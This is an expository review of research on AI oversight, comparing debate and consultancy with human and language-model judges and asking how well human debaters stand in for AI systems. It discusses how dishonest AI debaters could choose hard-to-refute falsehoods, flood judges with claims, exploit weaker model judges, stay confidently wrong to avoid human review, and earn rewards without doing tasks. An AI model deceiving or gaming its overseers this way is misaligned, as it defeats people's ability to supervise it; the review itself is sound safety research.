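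The same feature makes overall accuracy a poor measure of supervision. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time. A person who accepts all of its answers scores 75%, and so does a person who checks them, catching half of the mistakes but also rejecting one in six of the correct answers. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, someone who catches half of its mistakes but rejects more than about 2.6% of its correct answers scores worse than someone who accepts everything. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

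Experience can even be a disadvantage for the supervisor. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people who had never tutored judged, with advice from an AI system, whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. The novices followed the advice more consistently and became more accurate, while the experienced tutors often overrode it when it was right. People with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

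Deferring to the AI also saves effort. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that novices more often copied the AI's output or gave the AI the whole task, while experts divided up the work and reviewed it critically. People tended to complete less of the task when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding.

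One remedy is to ask people only about the cases where the AI is likely to need help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker correctly judged the accuracy of 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

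They then gave other participants different parts of the fact-checker's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the verdict was right but less accurate when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes this danger as a rater being "spoon-fed" an answer and always deferring to the assistant. When participants saw only search results and quotes from websites, they did better if the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, up from 71.3%) and no worse if it was wrong (64.0% and 61.5%). Showing two opposing reports, like a debate without replies, made no measurable difference in either case.

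With evidence-only help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% with experienced raters who had no help. By then, seeing the evidence no longer improved the raters' judgements, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgements worse.

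Dividing the work this way depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong. The combined rating used only the AI fact-checker's verdicts on the 1,638 sentences where the AI was more confident, and Jain and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 125 of those verdicts were wrong. If a model had learned to be confident in its mistakes, even fewer of them would be sent to a person.

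## Whether language models can replace the human judges

Human judges are slow. The judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* spent over a thousand hours on their verdicts, and a single session in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes. Some researchers therefore replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the models it judges. Carro and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models.

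A model can be useful as a judge even if it is less accurate than a person. Someone choosing between two oversight methods mainly wants to know which one works better with human judges. If models and people both do better with the same method, the models' exact scores don't matter for that choice.

### An early test on nine tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million model calls. Three datasets came with a text that only the debaters could read, as in the experiments with science fiction stories. Five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden text, so the judge was at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model than the debaters. The ninth included images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker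 models.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. When the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, debate also made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering alone, though giving the judge the text helped more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse judging debates between copies of itself than answering alone.

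Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants who defended the answer they would have given. Judges believed these consultants about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. When the consultants faced an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

The models are now old, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that training had prepared the models to answer questions rather than judge debates. If so, the results may understate how much debate can help people. The researchers suggested repeating the work with human judges.

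### People and models on the same ten topics

Carro and colleagues came close to doing this, with new questions. Their ten topics were supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror images of biological molecules, embryo models grown without sperm or egg, exascale supercomputers, pictures of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only funded research into them and gave up.

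Participants first said whether they thought the development existed. They then chose between the two narrower statements. Some read a three-round debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and others questioned a single consultant, before choosing again. Nobody judged more than one session. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 across five versions of the experiment. They dropped people who had failed an attention check or rushed, and sometimes removed others at random to balance the numbers who started with true and false general beliefs.

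Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. After debates, judges corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers and abandoned only 4 of their 38 correct ones. After consultancies, they corrected 16 of 39 and abandoned 18 of 41. As with the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage came from judges keeping correct answers. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger rise than debate produced, but did not improve accuracy overall.

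The improvement after debate is unlikely to be luck. Nineteen answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Carro and colleagues report 0.028 after correcting for their many other tests. But 53 correct answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing (the 95% interval is roughly 47% to 67%). The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points higher, but the data are consistent with anything from six points lower to 24 points higher. The change in accuracy was 19 points better in the debate group, with an interval of about 2 to 36. That interval barely excludes zero, and it isn't corrected for multiple tests.

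The questions are another weakness. With ten topics and 92 judges, about nine people judged debates on each topic, too few to show whether debate worked on most topics or only on some. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. In every example they print, the true position is that some development has happened or is under way. They also required debaters to stay consistent with the general position they were assigned. The liar in the aviation debate therefore had to claim that reliable supersonic flight had never been achieved, and the opponent could answer by mentioning Concorde. A liar who could choose a falsehood that was harder to refute might have done better.

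Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, mainly because 58.4% is close to the first group's 57.6%. But the rise wasn't statistically significant, and the true difference between the groups could be well over ten points in either direction.

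The model judges read debates from the same set. Most could already answer correctly without the debates, so in some additional versions the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold the false general belief and the other half to hold the true one. The table gives accuracy before and after debate, and † marks changes that were significant after correction.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs |
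|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% † | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% † | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% † |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% † |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8% † |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72.3% → 47.5% † | 44.2% → 39.8% |

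The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping for these results. Three of the five commercial models improved significantly in one of the two versions. GPT-5.2's gain looks small because it started at 85% accuracy, but debate removed about 37% of its mistakes, compared with 28% of people's.

The small open models did get worse, largely because they favoured whichever side came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

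### Voting, discussion and a mixed panel

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups using their answers from before the debate, and in 62.5% using their answers from after it. Giving confident people more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%, which is only two more groups getting the right answer. Discussing a debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence kept rising.

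In the hybrid version, each of 105 people read a debate and then discussed it with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were talking to. People's accuracy was 50.5% at the start, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, and none of these changes was significant. The models' accuracy fell during the discussion, from 98.8% to 88.4% for those with the true general belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% for those with the false one. But the researchers had assigned the two models opposite statements to defend, so the person was in effect hearing a second debate. A panel in which the models give their own opinions might work differently.

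Model-only panels had a problem that the human groups didn't. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate without having to agree, judges in the minority switched their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. Forcing the panel to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges based on different models, with different invented backgrounds, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, so adding more helps little.

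### When a critic helps a weak judge

Neither study explains why debate helps one model judge and not another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for the reason on tasks where a program can check the answer. It uses 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out an abstract rule and produce a grid that follows it.

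One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, the judge, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and defence. This baseline was fairer than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

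Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy because a judge who approves everything can score high on accuracy when the proposer is usually right. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. If the proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 74%, but F1 scores of 0.85 for "correct" verdicts and 0 for "incorrect" ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.43.

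The last two columns of this table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
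| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better or barely better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. The critic helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Adding a second consultant to defend the same kind of solution did not produce this gain on the code tasks, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

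Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example of each outcome. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only if s was smaller than n. The judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size at least 1 each, so the total can't be below 5, but the program accepted s = 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

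In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge made a table of test cases, incorrectly wrote in it that the program handled 0 separately, and rejected the critic's objection with high confidence.

Five pairs are too few to separate the two conditions, which either both held or both failed in every pair. The pairs that gained also contained the most capable models. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. A simpler prompt cut the gain on code from 14 points to 7.3 by improving the judge's performance without the critic.

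In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so on average the experimenters could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict directly. A judge is worth having when the critic may be dishonest, but nobody had instructed or trained these critics to mislead. The experiment therefore tests whether a weak judge can use good criticism, but not whether it would resist a misleading critic.

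### Whether people and models rank the methods alike

Two studies tested human and language-model judges with both debate and consultancy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, "alone" combines the first answers of the debate and consultancy groups.

| Study | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |
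| Carro and colleagues | People | 58% | 49% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 77% | 85% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | 51% | 48% | 52% |

Debate does better than consultancy in every row, but only Khan and colleagues found a clear difference for both people and models. Claude's difference of two or three points could easily be chance. So the agreement between human and model judges rests mostly on one study, which used stories the judge couldn't read.

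Debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge, but its lead was 10 points with people and 22 with models, because model judges were barely better than chance at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues had also chosen the arguments by how well they persuaded a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which may have put model judges at a disadvantage. Someone who ran only the model version would have picked the right method but expected about twice the benefit that human judges got.

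The last column is more worrying. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both people and models did better with a debate than alone. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people did better with a debate but Claude did worse. If they had used only Claude to decide whether to show judges a debate, they would have decided against it, and their human judges would have done worse. Claude probably did worse with a debate because it could already answer most of the questions. When the judges can't see the text that contains the answer, neither people nor models can answer beforehand, so a model is a better substitute for a human judge.

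More detailed comparisons between model and human judges give mixed results. In Khan and colleagues' debates, model judges gained no more than people did from asking questions. But the models rated one debater far above another, while people judged about equally well with either debater.

Similar accuracy doesn't make a model a good substitute either, because the model may make different mistakes. On the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues found that ordinary model judges were right 69.8% of the time after debates and people 70.1%, but this doesn't show that they got the same claims wrong. When the researchers gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people, accuracy rose to 78.5%. Higher accuracy may be welcome in a supervisor, but a gap of about eight points means these models didn't imitate people closely.

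### What needs human judges

A ranking can't show whether the better method is good enough. If people are going to supervise AI systems, someone has to measure how often people get the answer right, and a model's score can't replace that measurement.

Models also imitate real beliefs badly. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's general belief about a topic matched their answer to the narrower question 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models assigned a belief. These models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A person's refusal to change their mind shows how hard the belief is to correct, but a model's refusal may only show that it is following the first instruction.

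People and language models also have different weaknesses. A debater trained to persuade Llama could learn to present its argument first, while one trained to persuade people might learn the rhetoric that Liu and colleagues found effective on human judges. Experiments with Llama would give researchers little warning of the second problem.

Testing models also cannot settle whether people would check a critic's objection or just accept it. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested differed widely in this, so no model is an obvious stand-in for people. They also found that, in the three pairs that gained, removing the replies after the critic's first message left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. If that were true of people, human trials could be much shorter. But some of the NYU group's human judges made mistakes because they stopped after one round. Nobody has yet compared how well people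 judge the same questions after a full debate and after just one answer and one criticism of it.

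## How well people stand in for AI systems

An AI debater trained to win would look for the most convincing case, true or not. The people who have played this role had limited practice, and most of their judges could have learned as much as they knew by reading a text. Both differences affect how well the results apply to AI systems.

### Accuracy under best play

Let a(h, d) be judge accuracy when the honest debater follows strategy h and the dishonest debater follows strategy d, with the questions, judges and rules held fixed. The honest debater wants this number to be high and the dishonest debater wants it to be low. Researchers would like to know the number when both play as well as possible:

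V = max over h of min over d of a(h, d)

To find V, take each honest strategy in turn, find the lie that does it the most damage, and pick the honest strategy that holds up best. In this invented example, each side has only two strategies:

| | Plain lie (d1) | Careful lie (d2) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident summary (h1) | 85% | 45% |
| Point-by-point rebuttal (h2) | 70% | 65% |

The careful lie lowers accuracy more than the other lie in both rows. Accuracy falls to 45% against the summary but only to 65% against the rebuttal, so the honest debater should choose the rebuttal, and V is 65%. Neither side can then do better by switching.

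If the experimenters happen to recruit a summariser and a plain liar, they will report that judges are right 85% of the time, which is 20 points too high. With a summariser and a careful liar they will report 45%, and might abandon rules under which judges would be right about two-thirds of the time. More sessions with the same debaters would make either estimate more precise without correcting its error.

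Researchers can learn something about V without solving the whole game. For any one honest strategy h* and any one dishonest strategy d*:

min over d of a(h*, d) ≤ V ≤ max over h of a(h, d*)

To prove that a set of rules works, researchers can pick one honest strategy but must find the best lie against it, and to prove that the rules fail, they can pick one lie but must find the best honest answer to it. In the example, the rebuttal's worst result shows that V is at least 65%, and the best reply to the careful lie shows that it is at most 65%. With human debaters, either search stops when time or money runs out, and nobody knows how much the debaters would have improved with another year of practice.

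*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate experiments with people as one optimisation inside another, because the experimenters have to train the debaters before they can measure the judge. If they change the task, they may have to retrain the debaters or find new ones.

In most experiments, researchers also decide in advance which false answer the liar must defend. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average cases, not the worst case. An AI system that could choose its own falsehood might look for the one a particular judge was most likely to believe.

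### Debaters who lie badly

Weak debaters are a bigger problem if they are weak only at lying. Irving and Askell expect this of people, who may dislike lying or have had little practice at it. Experts have usually trained to be right about their subject, not to build a consistent false account of it, so an experimenter will find few people who are good at both physics and lying, for example. Experts in law, politics and philosophy may be exceptions.

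A hidden story partly solves this problem. It takes about 20 minutes to read, so the NYU group could recruit people for their skill at arguing and then give them the knowledge they needed, whereas training a university debater as a physicist would take years.

Human liars may also give themselves away through tells. Irving and Askell's examples are tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to invent something plausible. Suppose a tell exposes the liar in 20% of debates, and the judge is right in 70% of the rest. The judge's accuracy in the experiment would be 76%, but it would be only 70% with an AI system that made the same arguments and had no tells.

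Written debates remove tone and eye contact, and the NYU software hid how long each debater took. Readers seem to learn little from wording alone about whether someone is telling the truth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss political issues in writing with a human or AI persuader, then fact-checked what the persuaders had written. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". An inaccurate claim can be an honest mistake, so this isn't a direct test of lie detection, but it makes it less likely that tells account for much of the accuracy in the written debates.

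Using AI models as debaters is a problem for now because commercial models often won't defend a wrong answer. In this respect, a person who has agreed to lie may be more like a dangerous AI system than a well-behaved model is.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

A debater who has to defend a position may begin to believe it. The online appendix to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) gives results from 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. In each round, debaters were randomly assigned to argue for or against the motion. The researchers asked them factual questions related to the motions and rewarded accurate answers.

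The two groups gave almost identical answers before they knew which side they would argue. After they had prepared, but before anyone spoke, those arguing for the motion gave answers about 7 points more favourable to it, on a 100-point scale, than those arguing against it. They were also about 6 points more confident in the motion's merits. After the debate, the gap in factual answers was 5 points. Among 254 debaters at the online competitions, the gap was still 4 points on the second day.

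Debaters who prepare one side also think mostly of arguments for that side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains about 14% of the shift in factual answers and 44% of the shift in confidence, though the calculation depends on strong assumptions. The results hardly changed when they excluded people who had guessed the study's purpose.

The effect could raise or lower judge accuracy. Dishonest debaters who half believe their case have less to hide, so they may show fewer signs of dishonesty. But they may also lose track of where their argument is weak and fail to steer the judge away from those weaknesses. The effect is probably smaller when a debater has just read a story that contradicts the assigned answer than in the competition debates, because the facts leave more room for opinion on the policy questions debated there.

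Debaters who persuade themselves that their false case is true aren't necessarily worse stand-ins for AI systems. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write more convincing wrong answers without being told to deceive, and these debaters may resemble such models more closely than deliberate liars do.

### People against AI persuaders

In 2019, researchers used human debaters because AI systems argued too poorly. By 2026, the more serious worry was that people might not be capable enough to stand in for AI systems.

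Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI system. For comparison, some participants had a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

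The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could earn bonuses for each conversation and also win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
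|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, studied how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But they became only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by about four points. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

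If eight hours of coaching by the stronger player barely helps champion debaters, student debaters may still be far from the best strategy after a few months of practice debates. This makes it harder to trust people to find the best lie.

However, most of the AI's lead seems to have come from the speed and length of its messages. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

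Debate experiments usually limit length in this way already. Under such limits, a well-prepared person may be a reasonable stand-in for the AI systems of 2025 and early 2026. But the researchers had only instructed these systems to persuade by providing information. A system trained to persuade in 50 words might do better.

An older model also nearly tied with people in direct debates. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally gave it higher scores than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same scores for evidence, originality and how convincing it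 was.

Neither experiment had a correct answer, so neither measures judge accuracy. Greater persuasiveness helps both honest and dishonest AI debaters, so its effect on accuracy depends on which it helps more. Hackenburg and colleagues give one reason for concern. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People seemed to respond to how much information they received, whether or not it was true.

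Refuting a false claim may take more words than making it. If a false claim takes 10 words and a refutation takes 40, a liar with 150 words can make 15 claims, but an honest debater with the same limit can refute only 3. OpenAI's later rules allowed at most four claims per argument, which removes much of the liar's advantage. In a free-form debate, an AI system might exploit this imbalance far more thoroughly than a person could.

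### A missing text and a missing skill

In the story experiments, the debater and the judge could have swapped roles, because the judge was able to understand the story and only lacked access to the text. A debater could therefore often settle the question by quoting the right line.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate can beat consultancy when a passage is hidden from the judge, because the debaters show the judge evidence from it, while later tests on subjects such as mathematics, code and logic found smaller gains. This is the main reason to call the success with stories narrow. A future overseer may have all the relevant information and still not see why a proof is wrong or a program unsafe, and quoting the program to them wouldn't help.

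Some real oversight resembles the story experiments. If an AI system has spent a week reading a company's records, its supervisor may be able to understand any page but not have time to find the relevant one. Human debates about stories are informative about this kind of supervision, but much less so about cases where the supervisor couldn't follow the records at all.

Carro and colleagues hid no text from their human judges, but the judges knew little about the topics, so the debates could still help by giving them facts. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges facts they lack, and less when a judge has to give up an existing belief.

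They also suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate, because the judge can already answer the question if the gap is small and can't evaluate the arguments if it is large. Human judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others. This fits the idea that a wider gap leaves more to gain, but the difference could easily be chance. If debate stops working when the gap gets too large, successful experiments with a moderate gap can't show that it would work with a much larger one.

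The evidence on skill gaps is thin. The NYU group's code pilots were too small to show much, and their AI liars were too clumsy. The longest human trial with a real skill gap was OpenAI's work on physics puzzles, which led to obfuscated arguments. That is the best-known failure, and most of the controlled successes involved missing knowledge rather than missing skill.

### How judges respond to rhetoric and warnings

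The judges in these experiments are also stand-ins, usually for overseers with more training and more at stake. Liu and colleagues show how far rhetoric alone can move ordinary people. In each debate, language models argued over who had committed the crime in one of four detective stories, which the judge hadn't read. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device in its later speeches: fallacies, jargon, extra length, or an attempt to anchor the judge on early information. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the culprit.

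The four rhetorical devices together moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so a random sample of manipulated debates might show a smaller effect. But they also only told the models which device to use, and a debater that learned from thousands of verdicts could find more effective ones.

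Only 30% of judges who read a manipulated debate could say which side had used the device. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the device may have protected them, but they identified it after giving their verdict, and people may find it easier to see a device on a side they have already rejected.

These figures don't measure accuracy under best play, because only one side used a device in each debate. If judges would otherwise be right 60% of the time, an effect of this size would lower accuracy to about 51% when the liar used the device and raise it to about 69% when the honest debater did. Under best play, both might use it, and the effects could cancel out, or the liar could gain more because the honest debater has better uses for the space.

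Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as an effect of speaking order, but they kept the order the same in every debate about a given mystery, so some of the difference may come from two of the mysteries being easier than the other two.

Professional experience doesn't remove such weaknesses. Debate resembles an adversarial trial, where lawyers argue assigned sides and someone else decides. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained courtroom judges were susceptible to anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning. Replacing online participants with experienced adjudicators might help, but experimenters would have to test that.

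Judges in these experiments also know that someone may be lying to them, and knowing this can change how people use advice. In Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, 17 participants estimated the dates of historical events on a timeline, saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The instructions said that one of the two advisers would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead. In fact, a program generated both advisers' estimates in the same way.

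Participants also rated how honest each piece of advice seemed. They moved 67% of the way towards advice they thought was honest when it came from the adviser with the good reputation, and 48% of the way when it came from the other adviser. So the warning made them discount even advice they thought was honest. The sample was tiny, but an earlier experiment with the same design gave the same result.

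A consultancy judge who knows that half the consultants lie has reason to be suspicious of any advice. Someone who uses an AI system that is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious, and will probably accept more of what it says. People may therefore be less wary in ordinary use than judges are in the consultancy experiments. The difference should be smaller for debate, because two opposing debaters remind the judge that at least one of them may be wrong.

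### Do comparisons carry over?

Irving and Askell anticipated many of these problems. One of their answers is that experimenters may not need to know V. If one set of rules reliably beats another with human debaters, it may also do so with AI debaters, even if both accuracy figures differ.

The limited evidence is encouraging. Across the NYU study with human debaters and three later studies with AI debaters, human judges' accuracy in debates ranged from 58% to 88%, but judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every study. The ranking found with human debaters in 2023 therefore held with AI debaters.

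The agreement is weaker than it appears. In the NYU group's sessions with GPT-4, debate scored two points lower than consultancy. In two of the later studies, the debate and consultancy groups already differed in accuracy before they read anything, so the similarity of debate's leads is partly a coincidence. All four studies also compared debate with the same weak alternative. Experiments with people have a worse record on the harder problem of choosing between two sets of debate rules. Judges' questions seemed essential in debates between people but made no difference in Khan and colleagues' AI debates.

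The ranking of two sets of rules can also change when the debaters play better. Suppose the rules in the invented example, which give 85% with the ordinary pair of debaters and 65% under best play, have a rival set that gives 80% and 72%. Experimenters who tested only the ordinary pair would choose the first set, but the rival set would do better with the best debaters. A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same, or grows clearer, as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy grew in this way, but mainly with model judges.

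### Are failures easier to trust?

Irving and Askell also trust failures more than successes, since a method that already fails with people will probably fail with something cleverer.

In the invented example, the honest debater's poor choice of strategy made the experiment that reported 45% look like a failure. The unfavourable results of 2022 were also a poor guide to the NYU group's next study, though that study changed the comparison as well as the debates.

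Obfuscated arguments are a more convincing example of failure. In terms of V, Barnes and Christiano held one way of lying fixed and gave a reason to doubt that any honest reply would beat it, though they didn't prove that none would for the physics puzzles.

If people are worse at lying than at telling the truth, experiments with human debaters will tend to make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. That gives us more reason to take a dishonest debater's win seriously. It also makes wins by honest debaters weak evidence that debate works, unless the dishonest debaters had a serious chance to improve.

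### Will people stay the same?

Their third answer concerns the judge: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." An AI system may soon argue quite differently from any debater in these experiments, but the person judging it will have much the same memory, patience and biases. Findings about people should therefore remain useful even if researchers replace debate with another method.

This answer is the strongest of the three on the basic weaknesses of human judges. People sometimes overlooked evidence or became too confident whether they were judging human debates, AI debates or a single AI adviser. No one expects the next generation of language models to correct these weaknesses.

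But even if human nature is fixed, how accurately people judge also depends on what they are judging. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study changed their opinions much more after a conversation with a fast, wordy AI than after one with the same kind of AI at human speed. A judge who does well with two people writing 100 words each may do badly with two AI systems that produce dozens of claims in seconds.

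Irving and Askell point out that alignment researchers can train judges and remove those who do badly, whereas most social scientists want to learn about people as they are. So a company's overseers might be very different from a sample of online workers.

The overseer may also be an AI. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses an AI judge with written instructions to ignore persuasive language and watch for citations of nonexistent results. A model may follow these instructions imperfectly, and its mistakes may differ from a person's. If companies mostly use AI judges for training, experiments on people will be relevant only to the checks that humans still do.

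### What human debaters can still do

AI debaters are much cheaper than human ones, and training can bring them closer to best play. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides the first evidence that training models through debate makes them less likely to earn high scores without properly doing the task, compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. They also describe work on mathematical problems in which debaters became more accurate but learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. People may never find such exploits, however much they practise.

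An exploit that works on a model may fail on a person, though. The main studies of AI debates with human judges used commercial models without training them further on human verdicts to win, though they sometimes chose the best of several drafts. Researchers would need debaters with that training to estimate V for human judges, and more human-only debates wouldn't be a good substitute.

Human debaters are still useful for finding faults in new debate rules. They can agree to lie, change tactics after a single debate and explain which trick they used. OpenAI's team found several loopholes this way without needing thousands of debates or a realistic estimate of accuracy. There is little point in spending months training models on a protocol that a physicist can defeat in an afternoon.

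Researchers can now test ordinary debate directly on AI systems, but they could still start with human trials for protocols that nobody has tried with people, such as prover-estimator debate.

Human debaters could also help test whether people are good stand-ins for AI systems. The NYU group had people and GPT-4 debate the same kind of question under nearly the same rules, but GPT-4 lied too poorly for a fair test. Repeating the comparison with a current model that can lie well and doesn't refuse to, and with several sets of rules, could show whether those sets rank in the same order for human and AI debaters.

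## How to design an experiment of this kind

A researcher planning a new trial has to choose the questions first, because a poor choice can settle the result before anyone starts arguing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for a good task:

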